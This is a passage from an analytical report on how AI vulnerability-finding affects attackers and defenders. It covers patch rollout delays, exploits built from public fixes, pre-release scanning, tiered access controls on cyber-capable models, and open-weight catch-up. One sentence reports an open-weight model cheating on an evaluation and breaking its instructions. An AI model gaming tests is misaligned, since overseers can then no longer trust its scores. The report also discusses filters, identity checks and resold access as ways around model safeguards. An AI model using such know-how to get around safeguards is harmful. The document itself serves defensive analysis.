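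Even then, an update may not reach every copy. A large US power company once asked curl's developers to upgrade a vulnerable curl library that a scanner had found on its Windows computers. The developers couldn't, because thousands of applications install their own copy of the library, and replacing a copy with a version built differently would probably crash the application that depends on it. Stenberg advised the company to find out which application used the file, because only that application's maker could safely update it.

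Such delays are normal. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which patches for software on company computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Automatic updates are faster. In another comparison, silent updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, while manual updates took 41. Anthropic's policy is generally to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. At these rates, close to half of the machines would still be exposed by then, even with silent updates.

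The online shop has an easier job because its software runs on its own servers, so releasing a fix also installs it for every customer. But it still has to check that every server received the new version. OpenAI also controls its own servers, and its follow-up checks found merged patches that weren't yet running everywhere. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* includes treating a merged patch as finished work in its list of common failures, and recommends testing the deployed fix independently. For the invoice page, the shop can repeat its two-customer test on the live site, using two accounts of its own.

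## What do attackers gain from the same capability?

Attackers gain cheaper ways to find flaws, prove them and turn published fixes into working attacks. How much they have used these methods so far is less clear. Attackers were no quicker to target vulnerabilities disclosed up to mid-July 2026 than those from earlier years, but British and American agencies have since reported a rise in attacks by people using AI agents.

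### Which parts of an attack get cheaper?

To attack the online shop, someone would have to choose it as a target, find a weakness, confirm that it can be exploited, get in, reach the systems that hold something valuable, avoid notice, and then use or sell what they took. Finding and proving vulnerabilities covers only the second and third steps.

An attacker has an easier job than a maintainer on those two steps. The maintainer has to assess every report and then repair the real flaws, while an attacker with a copy of the software can test each candidate automatically, discard the failures unread and skip the patch. False alarms therefore take up little more than computing time for an attacker, and missed flaws matter less too, because one usable flaw may be enough. The advantage shrinks when the attacker has no copy to test. An outsider could study the shop's open-source libraries in private,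 but would have to probe the shop's own code on the live site, where failed attempts may show up in the logs.

When flaws are easier to find, an attacker is also more likely to find one while the maintainer is still preparing a fix. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. Echo's test suggests this rate could change quickly, because each of three models seemed to find about a sixth of the issues present. If one search has a 16% chance of finding a given flaw, ten independent searches have an 83% chance of finding it. Real searches often miss the same flaws, so the true figure would be lower. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and someone tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug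 they find with a language model as already public.

The other steps need different skills, and many attackers never need a new vulnerability. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by the US Congress's audit office, describes a February attack in which someone with little skill used several commercial AI services. The attacker reportedly got into devices with stolen login details because the devices had weak passwords and didn't ask for a second proof of identity. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that even the AI models that reached outside systems during security tests over the summer mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

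Czarniak reports that, in the intrusions Mandiant investigated last year, attackers most often got in by exploiting a vulnerability. To get further, they consistently relied on missing basic controls and unpatched devices.

Agents are starting to handle the steps after the first break-in too. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models recently solved the hardest practice network that the UK's AI Security Institute has built, although nobody had planted a flaw in it. A practice network may be easier to attack than a company whose staff are watching for intruders, but we can't assume that all of these later steps will keep needing an expert.

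### From a public fix to a working attack

When an open-source project publishes a fix for a flaw, an attacker can use the diff to search for that flaw in a small part of the program instead of all of it. This is similar to reviewing a pull request, except that the attacker looks for a flaw the change removes rather than one it introduces.

Describing a security fix vaguely so that it goes unnoticed among ordinary changes offers little protection against a model that can read every change cheaply. Vague descriptions may not help even in a project as large as the Linux kernel, which patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October, according to the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026).

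An attack built from a fix works on any computer that doesn't yet have the fix. Curl may release a fix several weeks after merging it, and in the meantime anyone can read the fix but most users can't install it. The delay after release is often longer, since even silent updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organizations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

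Models can now produce an attack well within this interval. Lbath and colleagues describe a June 2026 study in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used public patches to write working attacks on browser engines within hours. In October, the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had developed attacks against six releases of Firefox using only information that was public when each release came out. These are demonstrations by researchers on a few targets, and they don't show how often a model would succeed on a randomly chosen fix. An attack on a browser's engine may also need a second flaw to get past the browser's other barriers.

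How much an attacker gains depends on how fast they were before. Suppose a project merges a fix on day 0 and releases it on day 14, and a typical machine installs it on day 41.

| Time the attacker needs to build the attack | Days in which it works on that machine |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 11 |
| 3 days | 38 |
| 1 day | 40 |

A slow attacker who starts using a model gets almost four times as long to strike. An expert who already needed only three days gets just two extra days, so a model may not change much for flaws that skilled attackers already rush to exploit. The bigger gain is probably in flaws that were never worth three days of an expert's time, such as those in minor libraries with few users. Attackers could try to exploit far more of the flaws that published fixes reveal.

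The shop's own code is fairly safe from this, since outsiders can't read its private repository and releasing a fix also installs it. The libraries it uses are a greater risk, because the shop has to learn that a library has a new version, test it and release its own software again. An attacker may have read the library's fix before any of that starts. Projects could reduce this risk by getting fixes onto users' machines before the code becomes public, but Lbath and colleagues list this as an open problem.

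### How much skill does it still take?

Finding a flaw takes much less skill than it used to. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a cybersecurity reporter, admits to being "better with words than code". With two free AI models, Otto took six hours to find, test and report a flaw in WPIDE, a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites use. Another organization confirmed the flaw within 24 hours, and it received a CVE number.

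The models supplied judgment as well as technical knowledge. One of them, Gemini Flash 3.8, advised Otto on what kind of software to examine, a choice that normally takes experience. An abandoned program would have been easy to break but of no interest to anyone, and thousands of experts already study Linux, so a popular plugin with complicated features was a sensible compromise. Otto then followed the instructions without at first understanding some of the terms.

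The case doesn't show that a beginner can carry out a serious attack. The news site CyberScoop calls the flaw critical in its summary of the article, but Otto doubts that it will become a major one. It is a cross-site request forgery, which lets an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes. An attacker would still have to get an administrator to fall for the trick, and would then need some use for the site. Otto also covers this industry for a living and knew where to send a report. A reporter who had found nothing would probably not have published the story, so one success is weak evidence of how often beginners succeed.

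Public records suggest that many other newcomers are finding flaws. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 different finders credited in CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 in the same months of 2025. Finders who had not been credited in any earlier record since 2018 received 70% of the credits. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%.

Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that people without an established record can now find vulnerabilities. That is plausible, but a finder credited for the first time may be an experienced programmer who had never looked for security flaws, a researcher using a new name, or a company that has just started scanning code. Only 43% of the year's records name any finder, and few say which tools the finder used. Because the credits count people who reported what they found, they suggest that more people could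 find a flaw to exploit but don't show how many would want to.

### Are attacks coming sooner?

If attackers were turning fixes into attacks within hours, the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack on it might be expected to shrink. In May 2025, the NCSC warned that this interval had already fallen to days and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further by 2027. In June 2026, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a statement by the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), described AI as already shrinking the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation.

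Lbath and colleagues compared several measures of the time to attack. One uses the catalog of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA adds a flaw to the catalog once it has reliable evidence of an attack.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time from CVE record to listing by CISA | 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| Share of CISA's entries listed on or before the day of the CVE record | 24% to 30% a year, with no trend |
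| Median time from CVE record to the first public attack code | 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025, and 5 days in 2026 |
| Mandiant's mean time from patch to first observed attack | 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 5 days in 2023, about −7 days in 2025 |

The first three measures show no acceleration, and public attack code appeared later in 2026 than before. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, also finds that the share of flaws exploited by the day of disclosure has stayed flat. Mandiant's measure, however, has fallen below zero, meaning the average first attack came a week before the patch.

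These results can all be right, because the measures handle early attacks differently. Suppose five flaws each get a patch and a CVE record on day 0. Attackers exploit one of them 60 days before the patch and the others 0, 3, 5 and 12 days after it. The mean time from patch to first attack is −8 days, but the median is 3 days. CISA's catalog would not show the 60-day lead, since the agency normally lists a flaw at about the time its record appears, however long attackers have known about it. If CISA listed the early flaw on day 0 and the others on the day of the first attack, the median would still be 3 days, but the mean would be 4 days.

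Mandiant's mean of −7 days mostly shows that attackers exploit some flaws long before a patch exists. A mean doesn't show what usually happens, so it doesn't support Czarniak's reading that attackers often exploit vulnerabilities a week before there is a patch. It also isn't evidence that attackers build attacks from published fixes, because an attack that comes before the patch can't have used it. Most of the fall in the mean, from 63 days to 5, happened before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

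By CISA's measure, the NCSC's prediction hadn't come true by mid-2026, though it runs to 2027. The Five Eyes statement's claim is harder to check because it concerns the time from discovery, and attackers don't disclose when they discover a flaw.

### What agencies have reported since September

In November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use programs that security professionals built for authorized tests and that let a model run an attack as an agent. They pair these programs with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Security companies are also tracking a rise (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

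The attacks the NCSC describes are mostly old ones carried out faster. None of the weaknesses is new, and the agency believes good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. But agents search exhaustively and cost little to run, so they can take minutes to find a forgotten key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

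The most prominent of these programs is ARTEX, an open-source penetration testing tool released in July. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that attackers were misusing it within weeks. GitHub stopped hosting it on October 8, but a search of internet data up to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 90% of which first appeared after GitHub removed it. Some belong to researchers and professional testers rather than attackers, but the count suggests that removing the original did little to stop people from using copies.

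On December 5 the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI in campaigns against organizations around the world, including governments and police forces, since at least October. CISA had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI sees a shift to "largely automated cyberattacks" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). According to ThreatRoundup, the tools automate the work from the first survey of a target to the theft of data, while people still choose the targets and supervise.

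It is hard to tell from these warnings how large the problem is. The FBI named no victims and gave no number of incidents, and "marked" and "numerous" could describe very different quantities. Part of the reported rise could also come from better detection, because investigators now know what ARTEX looks like and may recognize an attack by an agent more easily than they did a year ago. Even so, several agencies with access to real incidents describe the same change within a few weeks, which is hard to dismiss.

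### Do the warnings contradict the records?

The warnings and the records are compatible, partly because they cover different periods. Lbath and colleagues included only CVE records published up to mid-July, to give CISA time to list each flaw. ARTEX had barely come out by then. The warnings and the records also measure different things. If thousands of agents tried stolen passwords and vulnerabilities from previous years, the time between a new CVE record and CISA's listing of it wouldn't change.

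The NCSC's statements show why this distinction matters. On November 3, according to Martin, experts hadn't yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found vulnerabilities. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. New incident reports may have arrived in between, but both statements could also have been true on the same day if attackers were mainly using agents to exploit known weaknesses.

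One of the two remaining explanations for the unchanged records is that attackers weren't yet using models at scale to exploit new flaws. Stolen passwords and unpatched devices still work, and attackers who can get in that way have little reason to spend money on research. Lbath and colleagues know of confirmed cases in which attackers used AI agents, but found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to such agents. On September 22, Martin reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record rate of patching.

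Or perhaps attackers were using models and the records didn't capture it. CISA's catalog lists only flaws that have CVE numbers, and a flaw in one company's own website normally never gets one. An agent could read every invoice in the shop without adding an entry to the catalog. The median also doesn't reflect changes in volume. If attackers exploited twice as many new flaws at the same speed, the median wouldn't change, and cheaper research seems more likely to increase the number of attacks than to speed up the fastest ones. A median of a few days may also be close to the minimum, since somebody has to detect an attack and collect evidence before CISA can list it. An attack that took two hours to build and one that took a day could easily be listed on the same date.

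The first explanation probably accounts for most of the data up to mid-July, because officials were looking for a large wave of attacks, and one would have left traces outside the catalog. It fits the fall less well. Attackers now seem to be using agents widely enough for several agencies to notice. The demonstrations show that attackers could build many attacks from recent fixes, but there is little public evidence that they are doing so.

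Better records could show how much attackers gain from AI. GAO notes that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do for attackers or defenders. Few incident reports include which tool the attacker used or whether the weakness was new, and investigators could start recording both. Counting the newly disclosed flaws that CISA lists as exploited each month would also help, in addition to measuring how quickly it lists them. If attackers begin to turn fixes into exploits at scale, that count should rise even if the median time from disclosure to listing stays at a few days.

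## Does scanning code before release put defenders ahead?

Scanning code before release probably puts defenders ahead when the code is new and runs on its owner's servers, because the owner can fix a flaw before attackers can exploit it. The case is much weaker for old code and for software that other people have to update. Anthropic argued in May that models like Mythos will eventually make software far more secure by catching bugs before deployment. It also warned of a risky period first, while models find flaws faster than people patch them.

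The argument needs four things to be true:

1. Owners can scan code before attackers see it.
2. The supply of serious flaws can run down.
3. Defenders' models find the flaws that attackers' models would find.
4. Fixes reach users before attacks do.

### Who gets to look first?

The online shop keeps its code in a private repository, so it can scan the invoice page before any outsider can. Anyone can read an open-source project's pull requests, but an attacker who spots a flaw in one has nobody to attack until the project releases the code and people install it.

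Even so, scanning new code may do little more than keep up with the growth in code. A check that catches 75% of the flaws reviewers used to miss still lets a quarter through. Merged pull requests on GitHub have roughly tripled since 2025. If each is as likely to contain a flaw as before, the number of flaws that get through would be only about 25% lower than in 2025.

Old code is a bigger gap for scans that check only changes. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied 7.5 years of releases of the OpenBSD operating system. At least 61% of the lines in the last version were unchanged since the first, so checking every change would have started from at most 39% of the code. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 87 were already in the first version.

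A scan before release uses the models available at the time, but the code may stay in use for decades. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) describes adding a networking feature to OpenBSD in November 1998. The feature had a flaw that could crash the system. Provos had reviewed the code, and OpenBSD gets unusually close scrutiny, but the flaw remained for 27 years until Claude Mythos Preview found it. Owners would need to rescan old code whenever models improve substantially, and attackers can scan it the same day if it is public.

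A company that scans its code before release has no head start on the open-source libraries it uses. An attacker can scan a library as soon as it comes out, and if the company finds a flaw first, it usually has to wait for the maintainers to fix it.

Public records suggest that owners are finding many more flaws in their own software. Lbath and colleagues report that the number of CVE records vendors and projects issue for their own software grew 2.8-fold in 2026, after growing at most 1.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programs, grew only 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that owners have gained the most from AI discovery so far.

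That seems plausible, but the organization that issues a CVE record isn't always the one that found the flaw. If an outsider reports a bug in Chrome, the Chrome team may issue the record. A flaw that a pipeline catches before release normally gets no record. The 2.8-fold rise therefore mostly measures the cleanup of released code and can't show how well scanning before release works.

### Are serious flaws sparse or plentiful?

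Lbath and colleagues describe the debate about the supply of vulnerabilities in terms borrowed from the security writer Bruce Schneier. If vulnerabilities are sparse, each fix removes a noticeable share of what attackers could use, but if they are plentiful, attackers can find another.

The benefit of fixing flaws depends on how many the program has. In a hypothetical case, an attacker has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw, and the owner fixes 100. If the program had 1,000 flaws, the attacker is still almost certain to find at least one of the remaining 900. If it had 120, the attacker's chance of finding at least one falls from nearly 100% to 64%. The owner would have to leave no more than two flaws to bring that chance below 10%. So even when flaws are sparse, most of the protection comes from fixing the last few.

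Reports of flaws have grown very fast this year:

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Share rated Critical or High | 46% | 56% (July to October) |
| Monthly reports of severe flaws at least ten years old | Baseline | 6 to 11 times as many (July to October) |
| Records that name an AI system as finder | 268 | 2,290 (January to October) |

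The monthly flaw count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The count should eventually fall if flaws are running out, but the rise isn't strong evidence that they are plentiful, because a better search method would cause an initial surge in either case.

The data on old flaws are also largely incomplete, since Lbath and colleagues know the flaw's age for most Linux kernel records but for only 2% to 3% of the others. Most of the increase in old, severe flaws followed the general rise in reports, as the share of old flaws grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Severity rose even within the same issuers and types of flaw. But records that credit an AI system were about as likely to be severe as other records from the same issuers, so AI may not be the whole explanation.

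Long before language models could find flaws, researchers disagreed about whether people could deplete a program's supply of them. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given program at a constant rate for long periods. Ozment and Schechter found a decline in OpenBSD, which they chose because its developers had long put security first. Reports of flaws that dated from the first version fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Using a model, they estimated that people had reported 67.6% of these flaws by the end, which implies that about 40 were left. The decline was still slow. Half of the reported flaws took at least 2.6 years to find, and Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had at first predicted a faster decline.

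In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. Known vulnerabilities per line of code fell in both projects. However, newly written code was not reliably safer than older code had been, so developers kept adding vulnerabilities.

Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how hard people were searching, so fewer reports could simply mean less effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing vulnerability fixes at Mozilla changed in proportion to the number of fixes, which shows that such counts can closely track the amount of work being done.

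The other weakness is that an estimate of the remaining flaws covers only those that the searchers of the time could find. The flaw Provos introduced was in OpenBSD for nearly the whole of both study periods, and neither study could count it. Gaynor, in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, makes the general point that a new technique can overturn every earlier belief about how many flaws exist, as fuzzing once did. (Gaynor works for Anthropic.)

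Curl is a useful test because it is small and many people have scanned it. Stenberg (2025) reports in *more views on curl vulnerabilities* that, as of mid-2025, curl's record for one year was 24 vulnerabilities, set in 2016. The October 2026 release alone fixed 22. The security company AISLE found five vulnerabilities in curl in the fall of 2025 and later found six more, one of them over 25 years old. By contrast, a three-week search of Wasmtime found nothing new in its last week. One tool can run out of flaws it is able to find while another can still find many.

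In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg (2026) proposes tracking how old vulnerabilities are when they are reported. If tools had cleared out the old ones, only recent mistakes would remain, and the age would fall toward zero. In April, the average age for curl had not begun to fall. But that average covers every vulnerability in the project's history, so it would change slowly. Scanning before release would also raise it, because scanning removes young flaws. Counting reports by the year the flaw entered the code would separate the two effects.

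Owners can sometimes eliminate or greatly reduce a whole class of flaws without knowing how many there are. Gaynor describes an old application in which every database query was open to attack. The team wrote one safe query function, moved all the queries to it, and had the pipeline reject any other method. This removed thousands of vulnerabilities within a week or two, and they didn't come back. The shop could similarly send every invoice lookup through one function that checks ownership. On a larger scale, Lbath and colleagues credit memory-safe languages with cutting memory errors from 76% of the Android platform's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025.

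### Would attackers find the same flaws?

Suppose a defender's model finds 60 real flaws in a program, an attacker's model finds 50, and 20 of these are the same. (The numbers are only an illustration.) The attacker's model found 20 of the defender's 60, or a third. If it finds a third of all the flaws, then its 50 are a third of the total:

*N* = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150

The two models have found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different flaws, so 60 remain unfound. The earlier estimate for Echo's test used the same capture-recapture method, which assumes that one model finding a flaw doesn't change the chance that the other will find it.

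The estimate is too low if both models tend to miss the same flaws. If the program had another 100 flaws that neither model could find, the counts of 60, 50 and 20 would stay the same, and so would the estimate.

Model-specific strengths have the opposite effect. Suppose the program has 60 memory errors and 40 logic errors. The defender's model finds 48 of the memory errors and 12 of the logic errors, while the attacker's finds 10 memory errors and all 40 logic errors. Both models would find about 8 of the same memory errors by chance, plus all 12 of the defender's logic errors, so the overlap is again 20.

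| Situation | Real total | Still unfound |
|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 150 | 60 |
| Models with different strengths | 100 | 10 |
| Models with 100 shared blind spots | 250 | 160 |

The overlap between two models' findings is a poor guide to how many flaws remain, but it directly measures how many of an attacker's findings a defender's fixes would block. In all three cases, a defender who fixes all 60 of their own findings blocks 20 of the attacker's 50 and leaves the other 30 exploitable.

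Evidence is mixed on whether different models find the same flaws. In Echo's test, most issues turned up in only one of the three models' searches, so a defender who relies on a single model could miss many of them. However, Provos found the old OpenBSD flaw again with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. Provos already knew the flaw was there, so this shows that cheaper models can find it, but not that they would find it in an open search.

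Maintainers also receive many duplicate reports. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) quotes the creator of Linux warning that if you find a bug with AI tools, "the chances are somebody else found it too." Valsorda, who maintains cryptography code for the Go programming language, calls many such bugs "shallow" to language models. A maintainer can ban someone who sends a bad report and expect someone else to send a better report of the same flaw.

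These observations are consistent if some flaws are much easier to find than others. If ten people search a program, about five will find a flaw that each has a 50% chance of finding, but probably none will find a flaw that each has a 2% chance of finding. Most of the duplicate reports that maintainers receive are therefore about easy flaws. Scanning before release probably lets defenders remove much of what a casual attacker would find, but a smaller share of what a patient one would.

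A pull-request check has an advantage because the diff directs every model to nearly the same code, as in SecPRBench. But an attacker can still search the released code later with a better model.

### Do fixes arrive before attacks?

The biggest advantage of scanning before release is that nobody has installed the code yet, so fixing a flaw caught in a pull request requires no update from users. A flaw in released code stays dangerous until users install the fix, which they are slow to do.

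Suppose silent updates reach half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days and manual ones in 41, as in the comparison cited earlier. If the same share of the remaining machines updates each day, the delays look like this:

| Days since the fix came out | Still vulnerable with silent updates | Still vulnerable with manual updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 92% |
| 30 | 46% | 60% |
| 90 | 10% | 22% |

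The research behind these rates is more than ten years old, so modern browsers may be patched faster, though large companies may be slower. Attackers ignore most flaws, but when CISA lists a new one as exploited, it typically does so within five days of the CVE record. If the fix came out with the record, about nine in ten machines would still be vulnerable at that point.

When a flaw is in a library, each program that contains the library has to adopt the new version before users can get the fix. Automating these updates helps only partly. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which projects accepted 65% of automated security updates to their libraries, although only 3% of the updates broke the build. Scanning also increases the number of updates to install. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks in the spring had more than five times as many patches as usual, according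 to Anthropic.

For slow updaters, cleaning up old code can therefore increase the danger for a while, since each published fix helps attackers find the flaw. The cleanup's value depends on how likely attackers were to find the flaw anyway. There was a reasonable case for leaving obscure flaws alone when outsiders rarely rediscovered privately known ones. That case is much weaker now that several people with similar models may find the same flaw within weeks. Attackers also sometimes find flaws before defenders do. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which attacks on undisclosed flaws lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. An earlier scan might help during that period, when faster updates can't.

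Some systems will never get the fix. Gellis (2026), writing for the news site Techdirt, points to dentists, hospitals and town governments with old technology and little money to secure it. Provos recommends controls that work even on unpatched systems, such as blocking servers from making outgoing connections they don't need, which makes it harder for an attacker who breaks in to fetch more tools or send data out. Provos estimates that three such controls would have impeded about 65% of the incidents in a set of public breach reports. The estimate is one person's analysis of past breaches, but it doesn't depend on how many flaws remain or who finds them first.

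### Where the argument holds best

The argument that scanning code before release puts defenders ahead is strongest where the code's owner also controls the machines it runs on. It weakens with each additional party that has to act.

| Software | Main weakness in the argument |
|---|---|
| New private code on the owner's servers | The check misses some flaws |
| New code in a browser or app that updates itself | Fixes for missed flaws take weeks to reach everyone |
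| Old public code with active maintainers | Attackers can scan it too, and nobody knows how many flaws are left |
| Libraries inside other companies' products | Each fix has to pass through several owners |
| Systems that nobody updates | Fixes never arrive |

The shop's invoice page belongs in the first row, and its libraries belong in the fourth. A missing ownership check is a logic error, which models often overlook. Attackers' models presumably overlook these errors too, and an outsider has to look for this one without the source code. But anyone with a customer account can try another invoice number, so the shop should run the test with two customers before every release, even when the scan finds nothing.

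## Do limits on access to strong cyber-models work?

Limits on access give defenders a few months before anyone can download a model of similar ability. The usual disclosure process takes about that long to fix a flaw. Nobody has measured whether the limits reduce misuse in the meantime.

### Four ways to limit a model

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can decide who uses the model and for what. The simplest control is to give access only to chosen partners, which keeps out nearly all attackers but also nearly all defenders.

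Filters allow a wider release by blocking requests that look like part of an attack. But a maintainer who needs proof of a flaw and an attacker who wants a working exploit may send the same request. As an example with invented rates, suppose one in 1,000 such requests is malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of malicious requests and 2% of legitimate ones. Out of 1,000 requests, it would block about 21, of which about 20 would be legitimate.

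Identity checks add information that the request doesn't contain. AppSec Santa (2026) published a researcher's account of security work that Claude's filters blocked in the morning and Anthropic's verification program approved that afternoon. But these checks vet the account holder, who may not be the person using the account. Some attackers already use illegally resold access to commercial models.

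A developer can also sell results without giving customers access to the model. The customer picks a repository and gets back a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user can steer the model directly. That seems right for exploits, but a list of flaws is also useful to attackers. Anthropic says the service scans code that customers own, but a customer's repository may include a copy of a public library, and any flaw in that copy is probably in everyone else's copy too.

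### From chosen partners to verified users

Anthropic has used all four controls in 2026. On April 7, it gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability soon and wanted defenders to use the model first. It also planned to test new filters on a less dangerous model before releasing anything as strong as Mythos to the public.

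That public release came in June with Claude Fable 5, a version of the stronger Mythos 5 that blocks dual-use security work. On June 12 the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using either model, and Anthropic responded by pausing both for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security industry.

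In August Anthropic began running Claude Security's scans on Mythos 5 for customers on its Enterprise plan, and started building the model into partners' products. Both give users results only. Then in October it divided its program for verified security professionals into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
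|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Confirming vulnerabilities, analyzing malware, responding to incidents | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on an organization's own systems, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, reviewed with the US government | 25 | None |

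The original Mythos partners moved to Specialized Access. Every tier bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. By default, Anthropic logs members' activity to check for misuse. It may reject an organization because of the laws where the applicant operates, or because the applicant's customers are mainly military, intelligence or police agencies. Anthropic admits that its filters still block some work that a member's tier allows.

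At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic evidently considers its current filters inadequate for the next generation of models.

OpenAI started with identity checks. On February 5, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, it launched a pilot with basic safeguards for all users and wider access for trusted defenders (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April it expanded the pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026). The highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained for defensive work, with fewer restrictions. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states OpenAI's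 principle that access should grow with trust, validation and safeguards.

In June OpenAI made the next version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive and more capable. It outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). A model that refuses less is more useful to defenders, but also to attackers with a stolen or resold account. By October Anthropic and OpenAI had arrived at similar access systems. Anthropic had expanded its small group of partners, and OpenAI had given its large group of verified users stronger models.

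### How soon do open-weight models catch up?

None of these controls covers a model that anyone can download. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM 5.3 on August 14, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave the model to selected security partners first and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case where a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, the weights became available to anyone about 143 days after the Mythos announcement.

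Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM 5.3 with Mythos Preview for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the results. In one test, the models tried to build complete exploits for known bugs in Chrome's V8 engine. GLM 5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). A gap that small could easily be chance. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a 6-point lead for Mythos to a 3-point lead for GLM, and it would be wider if the attempts included repeated tries at the same bugs.

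In the second test, models had to take full control of how a program runs, in 100 tasks based on open-source projects. GLM 5.3 succeeded in 4 and Mythos Preview in 6, while the older GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in none. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models have crossed a threshold, which is plausible, though four successes are not many.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a free rival is dangerous, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests these models. Lbath and colleagues report that CAISI placed GLM 5.3 about four months behind the US frontier. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in tests by the company Irregular, the model carried out multistage attacks but broke its instructions in a separate evaluation. A high benchmark score may therefore overstate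 what a model can do without a shortcut.

Other measurements give longer delays. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on short hacking tasks and in simulated company networks.

| Comparison | Delay |
|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 and Mythos Preview, exploits for known browser bugs | 4 to 5 months |
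| GLM 5.3 and the US frontier (CAISI) | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, short tasks (AISI) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, simulated networks (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
| Leading models since 2024, twelve security benchmarks (Lbath and colleagues) | About 8 months (5.4 to 10.0) |
| First published case of unaided discovery in real software (Lbath and colleagues) | About 10 months |

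The last figure is an upper bound, because people may have used open-weight models this way before anyone published a case. The 8-month figure comes from fitting a single delay to nearly three years of models, so it may be out of date if the gap is closing. AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

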